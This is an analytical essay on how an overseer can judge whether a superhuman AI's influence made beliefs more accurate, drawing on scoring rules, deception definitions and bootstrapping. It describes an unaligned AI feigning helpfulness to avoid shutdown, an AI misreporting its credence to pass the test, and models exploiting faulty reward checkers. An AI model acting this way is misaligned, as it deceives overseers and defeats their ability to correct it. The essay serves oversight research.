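# Judging whether a superhuman AI's influence made beliefs more accurate when only the AI knows the answer

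## The accuracy test for AI influence and what it needs

The accuracy test is the rule that an AI system may change a person's belief only if the change moves the person closer to the truth. The rule matters most for an overseer, the person or group whose beliefs the AI influences and who must also decide whether that influence was acceptable. An overseer who knows the true answer can apply the rule with simple arithmetic. When the AI is superhuman at the question, however, the overseer may have no true answer to compare beliefs with.

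A simpler rule would forbid AI systems to influence beliefs at all, but this would make them useless, because anyone who learns something from an AI's reply ends up with different beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises for students. The program is useful only because it changes what students believe.

An AI model told to inform people can change their beliefs as much as one told to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after. Belief fell by an average of 10.9 points when the researchers told the model to persuade, 11.6 when they told it to inform, and only 3.8 when they told it to persuade without facts or arguments. The groups were too small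 to rule out a difference of a few points either way between informing and persuading, but the informing model clearly changed minds.

Researchers have tried something close to a ban in toy settings. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a training method that gives an AI agent nothing to gain from influencing a protected part of the world. The method compares the agent's action with a default action and counts only the effects that travel along permitted causal paths. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, used this method to protect another player's decisions. It stopped deception, but it also rules out persuading, teaching and coordinating.

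One of their games shows the method's drawback. A sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and a receiver has to bet on it. The sender usually earns points when the receiver bets correctly, but in about one round in ten it can earn more by steering the receiver to a wrong number. Once the method cuts the path from the sender's message to the receiver's bet, the sender has no way to earn anything and the receiver has no information, so neither learns to do anything useful.

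A workable rule has to allow informing and prevent deceiving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often distinguish manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but they disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. Checking each statement for falsehood doesn't settle the question, because true statements can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and talks about recent crashes, all of them real. The friend may still come away with a badly wrong idea of the risk. The accuracy test handles this case by scoring the listener's final belief instead of the individual sentences.

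### Deception measured against the truth

Formal work on deception has had to make the same distinction, and most of it does so by referring to the facts. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) compares the target of a possible deception with a version of the target who can see the true answer. Under its definition, a signaller has an incentive to deceive if two conditions hold. First, the signaller has an incentive to influence the target's decision, and that incentive disappears in a copy of the game where the target observes the hidden fact. This ensures that the influence works only through the target's ignorance of that fact. Second, the target behaves differently from how they would in the copy.

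Ward and colleagues' main example is a shutdown game. An AI is either aligned with human interests or unaligned, with equal probability. The AI knows its type, but the human deciding whether to switch it off does not. The AI gains or loses 1 point depending on whether it acts according to its type, and 10 points depending on whether it stays on. An unaligned AI therefore does best by acting helpfully, which makes the two types look identical. In the equilibrium they analyse, the human never switches the AI off. A human who could see the AI's type would switch it off whenever it was unaligned.

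The human gains a point for each right decision and loses one for each wrong decision, so never switching the AI off earns them zero on average, while seeing the AI's type would let them earn a point every time. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that, with two players, if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision, the target does best when the signaller is truthful.

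In later work Ward and his co-authors put false belief directly into the definition. As Sahbane and colleagues state it, one agent deceives another about a proposition when three things hold:

- the first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision;
- the second agent believes the proposition, and the proposition is false;
- the first agent does not believe it.

Here, an agent "believes" a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition is false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that an experimenter can test this in algorithmic systems by changing the inputs and watching whether the behaviour changes.

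But the test requires someone to know the truth. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a strategy is deceptive before an agent may adopt it, and one step computes whether the proposition is true. That is easy in a toy game, where the program set the hidden value. Similarly, the researcher who defines the shutdown game can compare the human's behaviour with what a fully informed human would do, but the human inside the game cannot.

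Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the accuracy test to conversations in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. They had language models play both sides of dialogues, such as one where a seller tries to get a buyer to a house showing. The facts at issue are a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the house has a garage. To calculate their metric, belief misalignment, they subtract the distance between the listener's beliefs and the true features before the dialogue from the distance after it, then divide by the number of statements the speaker made. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

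They compared this with an older metric that adds up how much the listener's beliefs changed, in either direction. If a remark from the seller moves a buyer's belief that there is a garage from 0.5 to 1, the older metric records a change of 0.5 whether or not there is one, while belief misalignment records an improvement of 0.5 if there is and a worsening of 0.5 if there isn't. When 20 people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness, belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.738 for the older metric. That is a small difference on 60 dialogues, and the garage example is a better reason to prefer the new metric than the correlation is.

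The metric also works as a training signal. On the house task, Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to keep misalignment low, and it scored 0.11, while a comparable instruction-tuned model scored 0.49. They could do this because they had specified the true features of the house in advance.

Deception can be defined without reference to the truth, by comparing the listener's belief with the speaker's. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for single signals, where the listener's belief must conflict with the speaker's but need not be false. Its extension to long interactions, however, requires the listener's beliefs to keep diverging from the ground truth, meaning the actual answer whether or not anyone knows it.

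In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call an AI truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. They prefer truthfulness as the standard, partly because an honest system that is rewarded for false statements has an incentive to come to believe them. Ward and colleagues likewise warn that honesty gives weaker assurance, since a system could satisfy it by manipulating its own beliefs. The drawback of truthfulness is that someone has to judge it, and Evans and colleagues concede that nobody has full knowledge of what is true.

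### The test in numbers

Most beliefs that matter to an overseer come in degrees, so the accuracy test needs a scale. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to install a software update, and has a credence of 0.30 that it contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. An AI examines the update and explains its findings, and the overseer's credence rises to 0.80.

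The Brier score measures how far a credence lies from the truth. Code the truth as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, take the difference from the credence, and square it. A lower score is better. The accuracy gain is the overseer's error before the influence minus the error after it:

accuracy gain = (credence before − truth)² − (credence after − truth)²

The accuracy test permits the influence if this number is positive. For the software update it comes out like this:

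| | Error at 0.30 | Error at 0.80 | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | 0.49 | 0.04 | +0.45 |
| There is no flaw | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.55 |

The same conversation, with the same effect on the overseer, passes the test in one row and fails it in the other. On a yes-or-no question, any increase in credence improves accuracy if the statement is true and reduces it if the statement is false, so even a shift from 0.30 to 0.31 would pass in one row and fail in the other. The overseer can measure credence before and after the conversation, but whether the change improved accuracy depends on the fact, which only the AI knows in this example.

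The test squares the error, rather than adding up absolute distances as Abdulhai and colleagues do, because absolute distance rewards overconfidence. Suppose 80% of a set of statements are true, and someone holds each of them at 0.80. Their average absolute error is 0.32. If an AI persuades them to be certain that every statement is true, the average falls to 0.20, which looks like an improvement even though the certainty was unwarranted. Under the Brier score, which uses squared error, the average rises from 0.16 to 0.20, so the push to certainty counts as a loss. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that each person expects their own credence to score better than any other.

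The calculation also assumes that the AI's influence on the overseer does not change whether the update has the flaw.

### When the overseer can get the answer

Sometimes the overseer can look up or test the answer. The flaw may already be in a public list of known vulnerabilities, or the AI may supply a working attack that the overseer can run on a spare machine. A working attack settles the question even if finding it took superhuman skill, because running it takes far less. The overseer can then use the known answer to calculate the gain in accuracy. The dialogue experiments of Abdulhai and colleagues work this way, as do most AI persuasion experiments that score accuracy, because the researchers need an answer key.

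In other cases the overseer learns the answer later. The overseer installs the update despite the warning, and two months later an attacker gets in through the flaw. The overseer can now work out that the AI's influence was a gain of 0.45. That is too late to help with the decision about this update, though it adds to the AI's record. A break-in proves that the flaw existed, but even two years without one wouldn't rule it out.

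People are much better at telling reliable AI advisers from unreliable ones when they get to see the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people reasoning questions with two possible answers, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable advisers 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the reliable advisers 38% of the time and the unreliable ones 48% of the time. The questions were puzzles about physics, probability and logic that humans can solve. An overseer facing a question beyond human ability would have even less evidence for judging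 the AI's advice.

In the remaining case, only the AI knows the answer. Its warning about the update might rest on an analysis too long for anyone to follow, about an attack that nobody on the overseer's side could carry out or recognise. Evans and colleagues compare human evaluators of very capable AI to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The overseer still has both credences, 0.30 and 0.80, but no value to enter for the truth. To get a verdict, they have to enter a substitute, such as the AI's stated belief or a human judge's opinion. Whatever they enter is the reference answer. If the reference answer is "the flaw exists", the formula returns a gain of 0.45, even when the update has no flaw.

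## How the test turns into trust in the AI's own credences

An overseer who doesn't know whether the update has a flaw doesn't have to pick one row of the table and hope it is the right one. They can average the two rows, weighting each by how likely it seems. Let r be the weight on "the flaw exists", p₀ the overseer's credence before the conversation, and p₁ their credence after it. The expected accuracy gain is

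r × [(p₀ − 1)² − (p₁ − 1)²] + (1 − r) × [p₀² − p₁²]

For the move from 0.30 to 0.80, an r of 0.90 gives 0.90 × 0.45 − 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.35, so the AI's influence passes the test.

The expression simplifies. Someone whose own credence is r expects any credence p to have a squared error of (r − p)² + r(1 − r). The r(1 − r) part is the same before and after the conversation, so it cancels, leaving

expected gain = (r − p₀)² − (r − p₁)²

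The truth no longer appears in the formula. The test now passes exactly when r is closer to p₁ than to p₀. For a move from 0.30 to 0.80, that means any r above the midpoint, 0.55. The test therefore measures whether people moved closer to somebody's opinion instead of the truth, and the result depends on whose opinion is used.

### Whose credence to use

The example has three obvious candidates: the overseer's credence before the conversation, the overseer's credence after it, and the AI's own credence. Suppose the AI's is 0.90.

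| Credence used as r | Value | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's, before | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Overseer's, after | 0.80 | +0.25 |
| AI's | 0.90 | +0.35 |

If r is the earlier credence, the formula reduces to −(p₀ − p₁)², which is negative for every possible change because the Brier score is strictly proper. An overseer who judged changes in credence this way, without considering what caused them, would refuse them all, and would again be imposing the ban on influence that makes an AI useless.

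Using the later credence has the opposite defect, because the formula becomes +(p₀ − p₁)² and every change passes. If the AI had talked the overseer down to 0.05 instead of up to 0.80, that change would also have passed when judged by the new credence of 0.05. Asking people after a conversation whether the AI improved their beliefs is therefore close to asking whether the AI changed them.

Setting r to 0.5 favors whichever credence is nearer 0.5, so it isn't neutral. It gives the move from 0.30 to 0.80 an expected gain of −0.05. The formula would also work with another person's credence, but there is little reason to prefer it on a question beyond human ability.

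That leaves the AI's credence as the standard for accuracy. An AI that applies the accuracy test to its own conduct has to use its own credence anyway, since it has no other view of the truth. If that credence is 0.90, any influence that moves the overseer closer to 0.90 passes. The gain is largest, at 0.36, when the overseer ends up at exactly 0.90. The score doesn't depend on how the AI brought about the change, so a sound analysis and a well-chosen scare story score the same if both leave the overseer at 0.80.

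If an overseer doesn't know whether the AI's credences are better than any human's, a pass shows only that the overseer has moved closer to them. If the AI's credences are better, an overseer should usually want to end up closer to them. But an overseer who already knew they were better could skip the test and adopt the AI's credence of 0.90.

### Other ways of scoring

The same argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. Under any scoring rule, the expected gain is a weighted average of the gain if the statement is true and the gain if it is false. Both gains are fixed, so the expected gain plotted against r is a straight line. If the rule is strictly proper, the line is below zero at r = p₀ and above zero at r = p₁, so it crosses zero exactly once, between the two. The choice of rule affects only where it crosses. The logarithmic rule scores a credence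 by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. For a move from 0.30 to 0.80, the crossing is at about 0.56 under the logarithmic rule and 0.55 under the Brier score.

Dropping strict propriety makes matters worse. Absolute distance, for example, rewards overconfidence. If the AI pushed the overseer's credence in a flaw from 0.30 to 0, the push would pass even by the overseer's original view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the philosopher James Joyce has argued for strict propriety on similar grounds. He argues that under any other measure, the holder of some reasonable credence would rate a different one at least as highly, and so could switch to it without learning anything. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it.

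### Insincere reports and sincere mistakes

The +0.35 in the table used the AI's actual credence, but the overseer only sees what the AI reports. Suppose the AI's actual credence in the flaw is 0.10, but it reports 0.90 and persuades the overseer to raise their credence from 0.30 to 0.80. The test gives a gain of 0.35 using the reported credence, but the expected gain using the AI's actual credence is −0.45. The AI therefore passes the test even though it expects to have made the overseer's belief much less accurate.

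The problem grows if developers reward the AI for its score on the test, because the AI then controls two of the three numbers in the formula. Regardless of what it believes, it can report the same credence it persuades the overseer to adopt, which makes the term (r − p₁)² zero, so every change passes. If the overseer starts at 0.30, the AI gets the highest possible score, 0.49, by making the overseer certain that the flaw exists and reporting a credence of 1.

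An AI can also report its credence honestly and be wrong. It reports the 0.90 it believes, and the update has no flaw. The test again shows +0.35, but the actual gain is −0.55. One such miss doesn't mean anything is wrong with the AI. An AI is well calibrated when its credences match frequencies, so one in ten of the statements it holds at 0.90 is false. Over ten warnings like this one, the overseer would gain 0.45 nine times and lose 0.55 once, for an average gain of 0.35, which matches the test result.

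Overconfidence breaks that match. If only half of the statements that the AI holds at 0.90 are true, the same ten warnings leave the overseer worse off by 0.05 on average, while the test still shows +0.35. The average gain in this example is positive as long as more than 55% of the statements are true, so the AI can be quite badly overconfident before its influence does net harm. But the overseer can't tell from the test whether more than 55% are true.

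Insincerity and sincere error need different remedies. A perfect lie detector would catch an AI that has a credence of 0.10 and reports 0.90, but not an AI that sincerely reports a mistaken credence of 0.90. The definition of deception that Ward and his co-authors use wouldn't cover the second AI either, because that AI believes what it says.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* notes that if an agent would act the same way whether a statement were true or false, its actions don't identify what it believes about the statement. This applies to an AI that would issue the warning in either case.

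Sincere error may matter less as AI improves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) counts an answer as honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. It proves that, in suitable environments where the agent is in a position to guess correctly, the honest answers of an agent above some level of capability are exactly the truthful ones. If a superhuman AI were above that level, the overseer would have only insincerity to worry about, but the overseer would need to know that the AI had cleared the threshold on this kind of question. The theorem also doesn't make the AI honest. Developers can't directly reward a match between answers and beliefs when they can't see the beliefs. They can reward true answers and hope for honesty, but the paper stresses that the true answer and the honest one can differ.

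An honest answer in that sense also provides less information than the accuracy test requires. An AI with a credence of 0.52 that the flaw exists and an AI with a credence of 0.99 would both honestly answer "yes." By the first AI's credence, moving the overseer from 0.30 to 0.80 has an expected gain of −0.03, so influence can fail the test even when the AI's "yes" is completely honest. Eliciting the credence itself is a separate problem, covered in a later section.

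### When the overseer knows the error rates

Every shift failed the test when the overseer judged it by their earlier credence, because they considered the shift by itself. This changes if the overseer knows how often the AI's warnings are right, because they can then treat a warning as evidence, as a doctor treats a test result.

Suppose the AI gives a warning for 90% of flawed updates (its hit rate) and 10% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate), and the overseer knows both figures. They still start at 0.30, so out of 1,000 updates like this one, they expect 300 to be flawed and 270 of those to get a warning. They expect the other 700 to be sound and 70 of those to get a warning. So 270 of the 340 warnings are correct, and a warning should move the overseer to about 0.79. If the AI stays silent, they should drop to about 0.05, since only 30 of the 660 updates without a warning are flawed.

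| | Updates per 1,000 | New credence | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw, AI warns | 270 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Flaw, AI silent | 30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| No flaw, AI warns | 70 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| No flaw, AI silent | 630 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The average squared error falls from 0.21 to about 0.084. The overseer can calculate this before asking the AI anything, because it depends only on their original credence of 0.30 and the two error rates, not on the AI's credence.

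This is consistent with the earlier result. Pushing the overseer to 0.80 on all 1,000 updates would raise the average error from 0.21 to 0.46, the loss of 0.25 shown in the first table. A warning from a good source pushes the overseer nearly as far, but mostly on updates where a push is warranted. It still leaves the overseer further from the truth in 100 of the 1,000 cases.

According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, showing that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

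According to Good's theorem, free evidence is worth having because it might lead to a better choice. This doesn't explain why anyone should look when nothing practical depends on the answer. Graham Oddie took up this question in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*. He found that learning is worthwhile for its own sake when the value of beliefs meets a condition he calls cogency.

Conditionalising on evidence means adopting the credence you previously had on the supposition that this evidence would turn up, as in the move to 0.79 after a warning. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) showed that responding to evidence this way maximises expected epistemic utility, a general measure of how good a set of credences is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with a strictly proper score, free investigation has strictly greater expected value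 than not investigating whenever there is some chance that it will change your credences.

### Conditions on the exception

These theorems assume that what you learn is certain, true, and drawn from a list of possibilities fixed in advance. "The AI issued a warning" meets all three conditions, but "the update has a flaw" doesn't, because the warning may be mistaken. So the overseer has to update on the fact that the AI issued the warning, not on the warning's claim as if it were known to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Schoenfield has proved more generally that when evidence might be false, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalise on having received it.

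Software can blur this distinction without anyone noticing. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes an AI agent that asks an "expert" tool, itself a language model, whether to take some action. The tool replies "yes", and the system records the reply as an observation. In the code, this looks like a check against the outside world, but no new observation has entered the system. A more capable expert model would argue more coherently, but the paper points out that better arguments don't add observations either.

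The fixed list is a harder condition to meet. An overseer can keep track of two possible signals, a warning and silence, but can't say in advance how probable every hour-long argument would be with and without the flaw, especially when the arguments come from a system that reasons better than they do. The calculation in the table applies to an overseer who notes only whether the AI warned. If they also read the AI's argument and let it change their belief further, the error rates for warnings no longer describe what is influencing them.

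The assumption that the AI's influence does not change the facts applies here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who makes a statement true or false depending on what you believe about it, so that abandoning an incoherent set of credences would make you less accurate. An AI able to alter the update could likewise make its own warning come true.

### What happens when the rates are wrong

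All of this assumes that the overseer knows the AI's error rates. Suppose they believe the hit rate is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1, but the AI really warns about 90% of all updates, flawed or not. Each warning still moves the overseer to a credence of 0.79 that the update is flawed, and their average error is about 0.44, compared with 0.21 if they ignored the AI. Smaller mistakes about the rates are tolerable. With the hit rate still at 0.9, the real false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.38 and listening to the AI would still reduce the overseer's average error.

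An overseer can catch some bad sources without knowing any true answers. If the overseer's beliefs about the rates were right, 34% of updates would draw a warning, so warnings about 90% of them would show that something was wrong. But an AI that warned about a random 34% of updates would pass this check, and following it would raise the average error to about 0.34. To tell the random AI from the good one, someone has to find out which updates had flaws.

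An overseer who knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 0.1 and 0.9 can't calculate a single credence to hold after a warning. Depending on the rate, it should be between 0.30 and 0.79. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to people with such imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. So when overseers know least about the AI, they have no guarantee that listening to it won't hurt on average.

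### Why the AI cannot supply its own error rates

Estimating the hit rate, the share of flawed updates that drew a warning, requires a set of updates known to be flawed, and estimating the false-alarm rate requires a set known to be sound. If only the AI can answer the questions and it sorts the updates itself, then warns according to its own labels, it will appear to have a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, however bad it is. An overseer who trusted those figures would go from 0.30 to complete certainty that an update is flawed at the first warning.

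Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. The standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel, and Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* goes through it step by step. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She notes that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full, so the gauge was right. She does this day after day, whatever the gauge reads, and eventually concludes from its perfect record that it is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank.

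A log of passed accuracy tests can have the same defect. If the overseer uses the AI's credence as r, every conversation that moves the overseer's credence closer to the AI's counts as a gain in accuracy, so a thousand such entries are no better evidence than one.

Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, so each of her steps seems justified under the theory. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he holds that knowledge of reliability comes too easily on any theory where people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable.

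Titelbaum says the problem is that Roxanne is running a "no-lose investigation". She knows beforehand that nothing she does could count against the gauge, and an inquiry that can't undermine a claim can't support it either. He illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell tales of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he hasn't. The king learns nothing from the tales, even if they all happen to be true. A developer who trains an AI to describe itself as accurate, and then asks it whether it is accurate, is in much the same position.

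#### Asking the AI directly

The overseer could instead ask the AI directly whether its warnings are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) works out how much evidence such an answer provides, and the amount isn't always zero. Unlike Roxanne's procedure, asking the AI could produce an unfavourable answer.

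Barnett's basic principle is that a listener should trust a source only as much as they already expected it to be right. A source that is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or just guessing has a 3/4 chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If it vouches for another source with the same odds of being reliable, the listener should give that claim a credence of 3/4. If it vouches for itself, the credence should be only 2/3, because the only mistake a source can make about itself is to claim to be reliable when it is guessing, so all the errors are in the favourable self-reports.

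The listener has still gone from 1/2 to 2/3, but this progress disappears once the source might be systematically wrong. Barnett adds a third possibility, a source that always gives the wrong answer, and makes all three equally likely. The always-wrong source says yes when asked whether it is perfectly reliable, just as the reliable one does. The answer makes guessing less likely, but the listener's expectation that the source will be right about any given question stays at 1/2.

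A fuel gauge would be wrong every time only by a bizarre coincidence, but a capable AI can be wrong every time if it knows the answers and has a reason to misreport them, like the AI that believes 0.10 and reports 0.90. Its assurance is therefore useful evidence only to an overseer who already thinks the AI is more likely to be sincere than to be deliberately misreporting in this way.

#### Does the objection prove too much?

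Some philosophers think a strict ban on bootstrapping would leave nobody knowing anything. Nobody can check whether their senses are reliable without at some point using them. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen 2010) describes a familiar argument that this makes justified perceptual belief impossible. James Van Cleve concluded that any theory strict enough to rule out Roxanne's reasoning leads to scepticism. If so, some circular reasoning has to be acceptable, and the overseer might hope that theirs is.

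William Alston accepted part of this. He held that if perception is in fact reliable, a person can use it to become justified in believing so. But he saw that the same holds for crystal-ball gazing. If it is reliable, using a crystal ball to check its record will show that it is. "This is to offer a stone instead of bread," he wrote (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because people want a way to distinguish the sources they can trust from those they can't. The overseer wants the same thing.

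Reliabilists can reply that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses this reply: people can bootstrap with bad gauges as well as good ones, so the method often yields false conclusions and a reliabilist needn't approve of it. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, think a total ban goes too far and that modest restrictions are enough. Peter Markie, in *Easy knowledge*, questions whether Cohen's version of the case is possible. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) still finds both sides of the argument compelling, because using a method to certify itself seems deeply wrong, yet it is hard to say why a legitimate method shouldn't be able to do so.

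The overseer doesn't have to wait for this debate to be settled, because even the most forgiving positions help only people who have no particular reason to doubt the source. Crispin Wright holds that everyone is entitled to rely on basic faculties such as perception without gathering evidence for them, but, as Titelbaum notes, he would still require Roxanne to have evidence about her gauge. An AI is much more like a gauge than like the overseer's own eyes, so on his view the overseer would need evidence about it too. Michael Bergmann argues that once a person has real doubts about a source, reasoning that relies on it can't remove them. An overseer who is asking whether an AI's influence was acceptable already has such doubts.

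Roxanne can easily check the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank, because she can read the dipstick without trusting the gauge. The overseer can make a similar independent check on updates whose flaws have since become known, and estimate the AI's error rates from those. For the flaw that only the AI can see, the overseer has to assume that the same rates apply.

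## What a faulty or absent reference answer does to the verdict

To estimate an AI's error rates from old updates, the overseer needs a record of which updates had flaws, and that record will contain mistakes. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the AI, they mostly make its effect on the overseer look smaller than it is. If the AI makes the same mistakes, the accuracy test can pass influence that made the overseer's beliefs less accurate.

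### Errors unrelated to the AI

The arithmetic is simplest for plain yes-or-no answers, where accuracy is the share of questions someone gets right. Suppose the reference answers are wrong at rate e, independently of anyone else's errors. Someone with accuracy a matches the reference answer when both are right, on a share a(1 − e) of the questions, and when both are wrong, on a share (1 − a)e. Adding the two gives

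agreement = e + (1 − 2e)a

Subtracting the agreement before the AI's influence from the agreement after it removes the first e, leaving

measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain

If the reference is wrong on 10% of questions, an overseer who improves from 60% to 70% accuracy appears to go from 58% to 66%, so a gain of 10 points shows up as 8. If the reference is wrong on 40%, the same gain shows up as 2. The measured change has the right sign as long as the reference's error rate, e, is below one half. At one half the measured change is always zero, and above that improvements look like losses.

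A smaller measured gain is also harder to distinguish from chance. The number of questions needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the reference's error rate, so a reference that is wrong 40% of the time requires about 25 times as many questions as a perfect one.

Credences complicate the formula. Under the Brier score, the average measured gain has a second term:

measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain + 2e × [p₁(1 − p₁) − p₀(1 − p₀)]

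The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty, so the extra term penalises any move towards certainty, though often only slightly. For example, if the flaw exists, the AI moves the overseer from 0.30 to 0.80, and the reference is wrong 10% of the time, the true gain is 0.45 and the average measured gain is 0.35. The extra term accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.10 shortfall.

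But suppose the flaw exists, the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and the AI raises the overseer's credence in the flaw from 0.80 to 0.99. The true gain is +0.04, but the measured gain averages −0.04. With this error rate, a credence of 0.80 in a true statement gets the best average score, so the test penalizes higher confidence as overconfidence even when it is justified.

An overseer who knows the reference's error rates can remove this distortion. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed how to correct a score so that on average it comes out as if the truth had been available. When both kinds of error are equally common, the correction is

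corrected gain = [(1 − e) × gain against the reference − e × gain against its opposite] / (1 − 2e)

For the move from 0.30 to 0.80 with e = 0.1, this gives +0.575 when the reference answer is "flaw" and −0.675 when it is "no flaw". If the flaw exists, the first value occurs 90% of the time and the second 10%, so the average is 0.45, which equals the true gain.

The correction fails at e = 0.5, where it divides by zero because the reference carries no information. It also requires a value for e, which the overseer can get by comparing the reference with some true answers. Liu and Chen show how to estimate error rates without true answers, using many people's reports on many questions and one bit of information about how common each true answer is, provided that the people err independently. The correction also assumes that the reference's errors depend only on the true answer.

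#### The same formula in training

Developers face a version of this problem when they train a model by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. If the checker errs more in one direction than the other, the factor is 1 minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, minus the share of right answers it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. The model improved when the factor was above zero and got worse when it was below zero. Their mathematical model predicts that noise only slows learning as long as the factor stays above zero.

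Some models learn well even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, a Qwen model whose rewards were flipped on 40% of questions still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning, so a positive factor doesn't guarantee that training will work.

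### Errors the AI shares

Now suppose the overseer is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions when working alone and the AI is right on 60%, with independent errors. The overseer decides to copy the AI's answers and loses 10 points of accuracy. What the test shows depends on the reference:

| Reference answers | Agreement, overseer alone | Agreement, overseer copying the AI | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
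| The truth | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| An independent source, right on 60% | 54% | 52% | −2 points |
| The AI's own answers | 54% | 100% | +46 points |

The last two references are equally accurate. The independent one gives a weak signal in the right direction, while the AI's own answers make a loss of 10 points look like a gain of 46.

A reference needs to share only a small share of the AI's errors to make a loss of accuracy look like a gain. Suppose the reference is perfect on 80% of the questions and repeats the AI's answer on the other 20%, chosen at random, so that it is right on 92% of them. When the overseer starts copying the AI, the overseer's agreement with this reference rises from 66.8% to 68%, and the test records a small gain even though accuracy fell. An independent reference that was right only 60% of the time got the direction of the change right.

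The reference answers and the AI can share errors without anyone intending it. The people who write the reference answers may have consulted the AI or found the same argument persuasive, or the AI may have learned from the same faulty records. Using a second AI model as the reference helps only as far as the two models make different mistakes, which a later section covers.

Shared errors can also hide an improvement. Suppose an expert panel supplies the reference answers and is right on 80 questions out of 100. The overseer is right on those 80 and five more, and the AI then helps them get another ten right. Their accuracy rises from 85% to 95%. But the overseer now shares only five of the panel's mistakes instead of 15, so agreement with the panel falls from 95% to 85%.

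Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove the general version for yes-or-no questions. If several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, scoring them by the judge's answers exactly reverses their order. That condition is strict, but milder reordering happens in practice. When they ranked ten leading models on a multiple-choice exam using the answers of Llama-3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, the order changed substantially.

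#### What happens when the AI learns from the test

Shared error is easiest to handle when its rate is fixed, but if developers reward the AI for passing the test, training will favour whatever the reference wrongly approves. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted one defect in a checker for arithmetic problems, so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. A defect does this kind of damage only if the model finds the trigger often enough to be rewarded for it, so the checker's error rate before training is a poor predictor of the damage.

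References that a model produces for itself can fail in a similar way. In one run in the survey, the reference was the model's own most common answer. Over about 260 training steps, the share of correct rewards fell from 0.80 to 0.48 while the reward kept rising.

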